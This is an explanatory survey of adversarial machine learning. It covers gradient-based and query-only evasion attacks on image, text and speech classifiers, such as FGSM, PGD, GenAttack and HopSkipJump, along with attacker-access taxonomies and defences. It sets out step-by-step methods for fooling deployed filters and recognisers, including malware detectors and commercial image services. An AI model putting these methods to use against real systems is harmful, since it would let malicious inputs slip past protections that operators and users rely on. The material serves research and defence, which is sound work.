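# Open problems in adversarial machine learning: limited access, text, and speech played through the air

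## What an adversarial example is, and what the easiest attack assumes

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. Its best-known subject is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would judge it the same as before. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine, and an image-recognition app on a phone labelled it correctly. When they printed the same photograph with a faint computed pattern over it, the app labelled it incorrectly.

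The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes such attacks as "evasion", which changes the model's input but not the model. It distinguishes evasion from poisoning, which tampers with the data or the model during training. In most early evasion attacks on neural networks, the attacker had a full copy of the model, could slightly change every number in the input, and submitted the result as a file. Someone trying to fool a hosted text filter or a voice assistant across a room seldom has all three of these advantages.

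### The definition

Let f be a classifier, a function that takes an input x (a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel) and returns a label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and submits x + δ. The model under attack is the target model. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and a targeted attack, which aims at one wrong label t of the attacker's choosing, succeeds if

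f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the size limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give nearly this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They note that some papers require the model to label the original x correctly, while others count any change of label.

The choice between the two goals matters because an untargeted attack can succeed without achieving much. Kurakin and colleagues observe that, on a large image collection with many similar classes, such an attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. In speech the untargeted goal is often weaker still. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark that an attacker gains little if a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence". In malware detection, the only error of interest is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

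Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. Three norms are common, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents attacks for each. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so a limit of 0.05 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.05. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. The L0 norm is the number of entries changed, regardless of the size of each change.

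All three are imperfect substitutes for a human judgement. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the norm-limited setting "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but they defend it by arguing that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. A model that withstands those changes can still fail against such an attacker. The substitutes are worse for text and speech than for images, because one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and two noises of equal energy can differ in audibility.

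### Following the gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internals and mainly uses the gradient of a loss function. This function, J(x, y), is used in training to measure how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. Its gradient with respect to x is a list of n numbers, one per input entry, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the model's weights so that the loss falls. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss rises or, in a targeted attack, so that the loss for the chosen label t falls.

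A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough to change a model's answer. Suppose the score is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 10,000 inputs and every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The gradient of the score is then the list of weights. The attacker raises each input by 0.05 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.05 where the weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, so 10,000 changes add 5. An example that scored −2 now scores 3, and the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes". With only 100 inputs, the same change per input would have raised the score by just 0.05.

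*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument in general form. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the attacker can move the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit per input stays the same. Random noise of the same strength is nearly harmless because its contributions mostly cancel. If each sign in the example above is chosen at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

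For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the loss as if it were linear around x and taking one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

They named this the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a deeper network's to 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is visible, though people can still read the digits. Training the deeper network on inputs with random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% errors in one variant, 90.4% in another). Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, cut the deeper network's error rate under the one-step attack to 17.9%.

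Taking many small steps works better than taking one large step. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the sign step with a change of one brightness level out of 255 at a time, and clipped the image back to within ε of the original after each step. This produced finer perturbations, which confused the classifier more often without destroying the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described both methods as ways to find the allowed δ that makes the loss as large as possible. They ran the multi-step version, projected gradient descent, from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs found different perturbations but reached very similar losses. From this evidence, which came from two small image collections, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their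 adversarially trained network for small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences, although it somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

An attacker can also look for the smallest δ that makes the model give the wrong label. The earliest attack on deep image networks minimised c · ‖δ‖² plus a loss for the wrong label, then searched for the constant c that gave the closest adversarial example. This is slower than a sign step, but the attacker doesn't have to fix the size of the change in advance.

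The linear argument may only partly explain the weakness of deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each region. If the explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which they lay in different regions, and the line towards the adversarial image crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The arithmetic holds for truly linear models, but for deep networks it is better taken as an intuition that many small changes can add up. Multi-step attacks do not depend on the linear argument, because they recompute the gradient at each step.

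### What the attack takes for granted

Every step so far assumes that the attacker can read the gradient, that the input can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and that the model receives exactly what the attacker made.

An attacker with restricted access cannot compute the gradient. As Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *GenAttack*, that requires the architecture and the weights, and a model behind a web service returns only its answers. Text does not allow arbitrarily small changes, because a sentence consists of words and there is no word five per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". When sound is played through a room, the attacker cannot control exactly what reaches the recogniser, because the loudspeaker, the echoes and the microphone all alter it.

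Losing any one of the three does not necessarily stop an attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files whose inputs were counts of keywords. These counts are whole numbers, and in practice an attacker can add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file. The attack therefore picked, from the changes that were possible, the one that lined up best with the gradient. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The experiments also showed that a gradient can be useless even when the attacker can read it. The neural-network detectors had flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, and plain gradient descent stalled there after a few steps.

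Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images have to reach the classifier exactly as they were made. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and fed the cropped photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although nobody had designed the perturbations to survive printing. Adversarial audio has proved less robust. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) report in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* that Carlini and Wagner's audio examples, which worked every time as files, did not work at all when played through the air.

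### How text and speech enter a model

Software prepares text for a language model or text classifier by cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replacing each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each number, called the token's embedding. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that represented each word as a list of 300 numbers. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, including words with opposite meanings such as "good" and "bad", which appear in much the same sentences.

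The layers after the lookup are continuous, so an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But a small step along the gradient usually lands on a point in the 300-dimensional space that matches no word. Moving to the nearest real word may undo the gain or change the meaning. Replacing every word with a neighbour, the way an image attack shifts every pixel, produces sentences that look odd to any reader.

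Speech starts out more like an image. A recording is a list of numbers, the air pressure at successive instants. The recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, an open-source system called DeepSpeech, takes 16,000 such samples per second, so a single second of sound already has more inputs than the linear example above. The system turns them into a transcript in stages:

1. It divides the waveform into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a short description of how much energy lies in which frequency range.
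2. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running state from one frame to the next, outputs for every frame a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a special "blank" symbol.
3. A decoder searches for the most probable text. It merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so that the frame sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

The blank allows a double letter to survive the merging. Many frame sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the probability of the phrase is the sum of their probabilities. Newer recognisers often use other kinds of network and output pieces of words instead of letters, but they too turn a waveform into probabilities and the probabilities into text.

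The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "she closed the old door" and the transcript reads "he closed the door", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion against five spoken words, a WER of 40%. Insertions also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. An untargeted attacker wants a high WER against what the speaker said, while a targeted attacker wants the transcript to match a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attempt as a success only if every character matched. Yakura and Sakuma also tracked near misses with the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

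### From spam filters to speech

The study of adversarial examples began with text, and with attackers who had something to gain. In 2004 and 2005, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe this history in *Wild Patterns*, correcting the many papers that date the field from the later discovery that deep image classifiers are easy to fool.

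Research shifted to images in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio's group used gradient-based optimisation to find adversarial inputs. Szegedy's group found that perturbations too small to see could change the label a deep network gave to a photograph. They also noticed that an example made for one network often fooled another, which is now called transfer. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in 2014, produced such examples with little computation.

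Attackers who lacked the model's gradient first relied on transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) attacked a remotely hosted network using only the labels it returned for chosen inputs. The paper trained a substitute model on those labels and attacked the substitute with ordinary white-box methods. The hosted network misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples. Attacks from 2017 and 2018 worked without a substitute. They used the target model's confidence scores to estimate a useful direction in which to change the input, or searched for one by trial and selection.

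Attacks on text returned in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang misled language systems by adding distracting sentences to a passage. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues instead replaced individual words, with access only to the model's scores. They reversed a film-review classifier's label in 97% of attempts, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers judged the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers still matched the original sentiment. The attack's success rate fell to 70% on a task with sentences of about nine words, where there is less to change.

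In January 2018, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, made a spoken-command classifier report a command they chose in 87% of attempts, without knowing its parameters or architecture. Carlini and Wagner, in the same month, needed full access to DeepSpeech but could make it transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. Earlier targeted attacks had worked only between phrases that sounded alike. That October, Yakura and Sakuma got adversarial examples for DeepSpeech to work when played through a loudspeaker to a microphone half a metre away. They still needed full access to the model, and they tested only two clips of music and three short phrases, partly because each combination of clip and phrase took more than 18 hours of playback in a quiet room.

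## What an attacker may know and see

Researchers use "black-box" for nearly all the cases between an attacker who has a full copy of the model and one who has never had access to it, but they disagree about where the term stops applying. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses it only for attackers who get nothing from the target model and must work on a surrogate, another model that stands in for it. The survey calls an attacker who can send queries "grey-box", because the answers reveal something about the model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) counts attackers who can send queries as black-box and uses "grey-box" for those who know part of the internals, such as the architecture but not the weights. Two papers can therefore both report a black-box success rate even if one attacker had 100,000 answers from the target model and the other had none.

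In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what is assumed about the attacker, rather than by technique.

### Four axes and a side condition

The first axis is whether the attacker can query the target model before submitting the final input. The survey treats this as yes or no, but *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) makes finer distinctions. It describes attackers who cannot send queries but see the model's outputs for some inputs, and it separates attackers who adapt each query to earlier answers from those who send a fixed set. Time can also limit what the attacker knows, since someone disturbing live speech has heard only the words spoken so far.

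The second axis is how much each answer reveals. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels and receives a photograph of a cat. A label-only service returns "tabby cat". A top-k service returns the k most likely labels with the model's confidence in each, perhaps "tabby cat, 0.71" and "tiger cat, 0.12" for k = 2. A third kind of service returns all 1,000 scores. This matters because most small changes to the photograph don't change the label. An attacker who sees the "tabby cat" score drop from 0.71 to 0.69 learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the label can't tell.

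The other two axes are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much the data overlap with the target model's training data, in the kind of input, the labels, or both. If the target recognises bird species, photographs from the same source with the same species labels would overlap completely, a general photo collection with a few birds would overlap partly, and a collection of faces would not overlap at all. Quantity is either enough to train a useful model or not enough. Suya and colleagues set no number for this, but suggest that an attacker might check whether a classifier trained on the data comes within some chosen distance of the target's accuracy.

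The survey also accounts for public pretrained models. An attacker with no data can download a model that others trained on a large dataset. The survey classifies this attacker as having no data, but rates the quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. Good public models are easy to find for images but may not exist in security-critical fields.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), attacks did better on average when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. An attacker therefore gains from learning merely whether the target has a defence, which the axes do not capture.

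### Three cases

An attacker may be unable to query a malware filter inside a company. The attacker sends the malicious program to a victim and never sees how the filter classifies a trial version, so the second axis does not apply. They may well have a large collection of other malware, which would count as data with partial overlap and sufficient quantity. The attack is still hard, because the attacker gets no feedback on whether a change helped.

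A cloud service that labels photographs accepts queries, usually for a fee and up to a rate limit. Its training data are typically secret. Suya and colleagues consider top-k scores the most likely kind of answer, because one large service has tens of thousands of labels and ordinary customers don't want a score for each. But *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) states that such services often reveal only the top label. Practice probably varies between services, and it varies even within face recognition. The survey's example of a label-only system is a face-recognition tool that reports match or mismatch, but *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) studies a commercial face-comparison service that returns a confidence score for every pair of photographs. Because there are only two possible outcomes, that one score is about as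 informative as a full list.

The third case is a model sealed inside hardware that the attacker owns. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps the model's weights encrypted while still letting the owner run the model. The attacker can query the model as often as they want and may see every score. No provider charges for queries or watches for suspicious ones, so the main constraint is computing time. This is the best position on the first two axes for an attacker without access to the model's internals.

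### Combinations without an attack

Attackers differ in the quality of their data (three levels), its quantity (two levels) and their access to the model (four kinds: no queries, or queries that return one of three kinds of answer). This gives 24 combinations, half of which were empty in 2023.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little or none | attacks exist | attacks exist | one attack | attacks exist |
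| No overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Partial overlap, too little | attacks exist | none | none | attacks exist |
| Partial overlap, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Complete overlap, too little | attacks exist | attacks exist | none | attacks exist |
| Complete overlap, plenty | attacks exist | attacks exist | none | attacks exist |

The empty rows are a problem for the field because researchers had mostly assumed that attackers had either no data or data of exactly the right kind. Hardly anyone can sample from a company's private training set, but anyone can gather large numbers of loosely related pictures from the internet.

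Part of this gap has since closed. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a public reference model and between 1,000 and 9,000 images unlike the target's. Query attacks commonly try random changes to see which ones help. Liu and colleagues compute the reference model's gradients on the attacker's images and train a small network to compress those gradients. They then draw the random changes from the compressed space, so the attack uses fewer queries on changes that would not affect any model's output. They added this step to one score-based and three label-only attacks.

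In one test the target was a bird classifier trained from scratch. The ordinary label-only attack needed a median change of 1.81 in Euclidean length. The median fell to between 0.75 and 0.77 when the attacker's data were face photographs, and to about 0.6 when they were general photographs. The improvement from face photographs suggests that networks share sensitivities to low-level features, the explanation Liu and colleagues favour. It is debatable whether the test counts as "no overlap", because the public reference model may itself have learned from pictures of birds.

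The survey listed no label-only attack that used a pretrained surrogate, a gap the table does not show. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents one and reports about five times the success rate of earlier methods at query budgets of 100 and 250. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines several surrogates, also in the label-only setting.

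The top-k column seems to have changed much less. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer "top-K" attack, but the name is misleading here. It refers to the attacker's goal of replacing all of the model's K leading labels at once, and the attack needs the scores of every class.

### When the attacker who saw more did worse

Suya and colleagues suspected that the top-k column was empty because the problem is hard and not only because nobody had tried, so they built an attack for it. Targeted attacks are the hard case. An untargeted attacker wants to lower the correct label's score, which stays visible at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. A targeted attacker wants to raise the score of some label t, which at first is usually too far down the list to appear.

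The only earlier top-k attack, from 2018, gets round this by starting from a real image of class t, which the model labels t, and moving step by step towards the original picture while keeping t among the top k labels. Suya and colleagues applied the same idea to Square Attack, a strong score-based method that alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. Square Attack performed even worse with the 2018 attack's fixed rule for when to move closer to the original, so they replaced the rule with a threshold that halves whenever ten attempts in a row bring no progress.

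The attacks were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top score visible. The new attack clearly outperformed the 2018 one as the number of queries grew, but it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the predicted labels, over most of the query range.

Taken at face value, the result would mean that a service becomes safer by publishing its top score, and that cannot be right. An attacker who receives a label and a score can ignore the score and run SignFlip. For any query budget, then,

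best success with labels only ≤ best success with top-k scores ≤ best success with all scores,

where "best" refers to the best possible attack and not the best one known. If measured success runs the other way, the method is wasting information. Scores are certainly worth something when all of them are visible: Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at 20% success after 10,000 queries, against nearly 100% with the full list. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likewise calls score-based attacks generally the stronger kind. A good top-k attack ought to land somewhere in between, and a provider who tests a top-k service only with top-k attacks will overrate its safety.

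Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, found a similar reversal on a different task. Yao attacked classifiers that judge whether a picture is a photograph or came from a particular image generator, and varied only what the classifiers returned. Attacks on the simplest classifier succeeded 91% of the time when it returned a single score, 75% when it returned the top label and 100% when it returned only yes or no. The attack procedure differed somewhat between the kinds of answer, so the exact order means little, but a yes or no was clearly enough for the attack to succeed.

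The attack's success rate fell to zero when the same classifier could also decline to answer. The attacker's task had also changed, because a classifier that abstains on doubtful images accepts fewer images. Yao does not take the zero success rate as proof of robustness.

Yao proves a bound showing that short answers can protect a model under strict conditions. Suppose the model has a secret part, each answer is one of M symbols, and any single fixed input would succeed against at most a fraction ρ of the possible secrets. After q queries there are at most M^q possible sequences of answers, each leading to one final input, so the attacker's chance of success is at most M^q · ρ. If ρ is one in a million and the answers are yes or no, ten queries allow 1,024 sequences and a success chance of at most about 0.1%. Twenty queries allow 1,048,576 sequences, which pushes the bound above 1, so it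 no longer guarantees any protection. The bound is also useful only if ρ is tiny. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so a single input may work against many of the possible secrets, making ρ too large for the bound to help even with few queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack on four commercial image-labelling services that needed only 10 to 20 queries.

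### Access and useful information

Access is what the attacker is allowed to observe. Those observations are useful to the extent that they narrow the search for a perturbation that works. Access and useful information often go together, but there are clear cases of each without the other.

An attacker can recover the secret weights of Yao's simplest classifier just by querying it. The classifier has a public network that turns an image into p numbers, called features, followed by one layer of secret weights. It returns a probability for each label, and the logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities is a weighted sum of the features. Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation per label, and p suitable queries are enough to solve for every secret weight. In the experiment, a copy made from 2,048 queries reproduced the classifier's scores to within about 0.00000007.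 Attacks developed on the copy worked practically as well as attacks that used the real weights, so an attacker whose access was black-box by every definition had in effect gained white-box knowledge.

A defender can also leave the scores visible but make them less useful. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random factor. A positive factor changes the confidence figures without changing the order of the labels. This hampers an attacker who compares the scores of two nearly identical images, but not one who uses only the labels.

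The hardest test of the distinction is a model whose internals the attacker can fully see but whose gradients are little help in finding an attack. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, produced such models by changing how a classifier learns. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the network directly to raise the probability of the correct label. In reinforcement training, the network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. This takes about 20 times as many passes through the data and lowers accuracy slightly. On small colour photographs in ten classes, the supervised network scored 90.7% and the reinforcement-trained one 88.5%.

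Projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step white-box attack, cut the supervised network's accuracy to 5% but the reinforcement-trained network's only to 56%. Zou and colleagues trace the difference to the gradients. They compared the directions of successive gradients during the attack, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The supervised network averaged about 0.8, and the reinforcement-trained one dropped to about −0.2. Two steps of length 0.3 move the image 0.57 in total when their directions agree at 0.8, but only 0.38 at −0.2, where much of the movement cancels out over 250 steps. The reinforcement-trained network's gradients were also about a sixth as large, so each step gained less.

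The gap nearly vanished under other attacks. These used different settings, so the fair comparison is between the two networks under the same attack:

| Accuracy under attack | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Gradient attack with adaptive step size | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

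In the last row, the reinforcement-trained network had 49% accuracy in the transfer test on images computed from its own gradients, but only 8% on images computed on the supervised network. The attack that didn't use the target's weights was therefore far more effective. Giving attackers the weights still doesn't protect a network, since they can also train a supervised network and compute the images on that instead. The test also favoured transfer, because both networks had the same architecture and training data.

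The gradients also contained useful information. The attack in the second row uses the same gradients as the first but adjusts its step size as it runs, which removed almost the entire advantage. Simple gradient descent had a similar problem in Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, where it stalled in flat regions. In both cases the model was easy to fool, but one method of searching for its weakness was poor.

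Zou and colleagues got a more general gain by adding adversarial training. Under Square Attack, the combined network kept 32% accuracy, compared with 20% for a supervised network with adversarial training. On adversarial examples made using the plain supervised network, the accuracies were 31% and 10%.

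## Finding a direction from the model's answers alone

An attacker who sees the model's scores can measure its gradient without access to the weights. Let F(x) be the score that the target model gives to the label the attacker wants. To learn how F responds to a single input, such as the red value of one pixel, the attacker raises that input by a small amount h and queries the model, lowers it by h and queries again, and computes

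[F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This is a two-sided finite difference. If h is 0.001 and the two scores are 0.1203 and 0.1201, the slope is 0.0002 / 0.002 = 0.1.

The method needs two queries for every input. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 inputs, so one full gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries, and a multi-step attack needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, used fewer queries per step by measuring and changing only a few inputs at a time. Still, when Alzantot and colleagues used it for targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on only 18% of the images, and the successful attacks took a median of 2.6 million queries.

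### Slopes along random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured slopes along random directions instead of one input at a time. The attacker draws a list u of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per input, and queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. With n such lists, the estimate of the gradient is

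ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

A direction gets a large positive weight in this sum if the score rises steeply along it, a negative weight if the score falls, and almost no weight if the score is flat. For small σ, the sum equals the true gradient on average. The attacker then takes the usual sign step with ĝ in place of the true gradient, and draws new random lists for the next step.

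The method saves queries because the attacker can act on a very rough estimate of the gradient. Take the earlier linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Finite differences would need 20,000 queries to estimate its full gradient. An estimate from 25 random directions uses only 50 queries and covers all 10,000 inputs, though it has the right sign for only about 52% of them. If the attacker moves every input by 0.05 according to its estimated sign, the score rises by about 0.2. With the same 50 queries, finite differences would get the signs of 25 inputs right, but moving those inputs by 0.05 would raise the score by only 25 × 0.0005 = 0.0125. Over many small steps, the random-direction estimate gets different signs wrong each time, but a slight majority remains correct at each step.

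Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1). It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries. At 50 queries per estimate, the median attack took 231 steps and used about 2% of the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient.

### Trial and selection

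Other score-based attacks make no estimate of the gradient at all. GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm, which maintains a small population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best:

1. Make six copies of the image, each with different random noise within the size limit.
2. Query the model with each copy and compute its fitness: the logarithm of the target label's score minus the logarithm of all the other scores added together.
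3. Stop if the fittest copy receives the target label. Otherwise, carry it over unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other five places with children. Each child has two parents, drawn at random with a preference for fitter ones, and takes each pixel value from one parent or the other.
5. Add fresh noise to some of each child's values, clip the result to the size limit, and return to step 2.

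On 100 ImageNet photographs, with the same limit of 0.05, the basic version always succeeded but took a median of 97,493 queries. Two changes cut the median to 11,081. The attack generated its noise on a coarse 96-by-96 grid and enlarged it to fit the image, so neighbouring pixels changed together and the attack had far fewer values to search. It also made its random changes smaller and less frequent whenever progress stalled.

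It is unclear whether GenAttack needed fewer queries than the random-direction attack. Alzantot and colleagues reported 14,737 queries for the random-direction attack, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550. GenAttack had a clearer advantage over ZOO, the finite-difference attack, when the defender compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. GenAttack succeeded on 89% of ImageNet photographs, with a larger limit of 0.15, while ZOO succeeded on none. Compression can round away a tiny change to one pixel, so ZOO probably measured many slopes as zero.

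Square Attack, the random-patch method that Suya and colleagues adapted for top-k scores, is simpler still. It keeps one candidate instead of a population and changes it only when a new square patch improves the score. Each patch takes one query to test. It shifts each colour within the square up or down by the full permitted amount, so no query tests a smaller change. Neighbouring pixels move together, as in GenAttack's coarse grid. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.

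### Walking along the decision boundary

All these methods compare scores, which a label-only attacker can't see. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the candidate image many times and counting how often the model still gave the target label. That share rises gradually as the image moves further into the region where the model gives the target label, so the attacker can estimate its slope as before. Each substitute score took 50 queries and each gradient estimate took 50 scores, so a single step took 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

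*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses labels more directly. It works at the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes from one label to another. The attack starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original. For an untargeted attack, this can be the original under heavy noise, and for a targeted attack, it can be any photograph of the target class. The attack then repeats the following steps to bring this image closer to the original.

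The attacker uses binary search to find the boundary, the point where the label changes on the straight line between the wrongly labelled image and the original. The attacker first queries the midpoint. If it still has the wrong label, the boundary lies between it and the original; otherwise, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the wrongly labelled image. Each query halves the remaining interval, so an interval of length 10 shrinks to just under 0.01 (10 / 1,024) after ten queries. HopSkipJump's stopping rule is much stricter and takes about 26 halvings for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but these are still a small part of the attack's total queries.

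**A direction from yes-or-no answers.** From the boundary point x, the attacker makes B small random moves of length δ in directions u₁ to u_B, and asks after each whether the image still has the wrong label. With φ = +1 for yes and −1 for no, the estimated direction is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.

Close up, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the random moves land on each side. Adding the moves that kept the wrong label and subtracting those that lost it gives, on average, a direction perpendicular to the boundary. Further from the boundary, every answer would be the same and the sum would be noise. The binary search always stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so slightly too many moves keep the wrong label. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each answer before computing the sum.

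The attacker steps from x in the direction v, further into the wrong-label region, then runs another binary search along the line back to the original. A two-dimensional example shows why the new boundary point is closer. The original is at (0, 0), and the boundary is the horizontal line at height 3, with the wrong label above it. The current point is (4, 3), at distance 5. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance, so the attacker moves straight up to (4, 8). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), at distance 3.35. The second step has length 3.35 / √2 = 2.37 and leads to a boundary point at distance 3.11, where the smallest possible distance is 3.

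The first round spends 100 queries on the direction, and round t spends 100√t. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the median Euclidean length of the perturbation fell as follows:

| Queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

A perturbation of length 10.95, spread evenly, would change each colour value by about 7 levels out of 255, and one of length 0.84 would change it by about half a level. Boundary Attack, the best-known earlier method, still had a perturbation of length 31.95 after 5,000 queries in an untargeted attack. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both try random moves, but Boundary Attack discards those after which the model no longer gives the wrong label, while HopSkipJump uses them to help estimate which direction to move in.

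Targeted attacks remained much harder. Within 25,000 queries, HopSkipJump did not match the perturbations that white-box targeted attacks found on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the starting point, since an arbitrary photograph of the target class can lead the search to a boundary point that is only locally the best. They also note that every label-only attack of the time needed answers from near the boundary. A classifier that answered "unknown" when its confidence was low would withhold those answers. This fits Yao's later experiment, in which the attack's success rate fell to zero once the classifier could decline to answer.

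### A model that answers at random

HopSkipJump assumes that the model always gives the same image the same label. Some defences deliberately break this assumption, for instance by randomly cropping each image or adding noise to it before classifying it. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found in *PopSkipJump* that the attack failed even when only one answer in 20 was wrong.

The binary search is the most fragile part. After one wrong answer, it discards the half of the interval that contains the boundary and never returns to it. With an error rate of 5%, a ten-query search has a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per decision to 0.7%, but triples the number of queries at every point, including those where the answer is not in doubt.

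PopSkipJump instead estimates where the boundary lies. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. Three numbers describe the curve: where its middle lies, how steep it is, and how often the model errs even far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating every combination of the three as equally likely. It queries the point whose answer should reveal the most about them, updates the probabilities, and repeats. It stops when ten more search queries would save no more than about ten queries in the direction estimate that follows.

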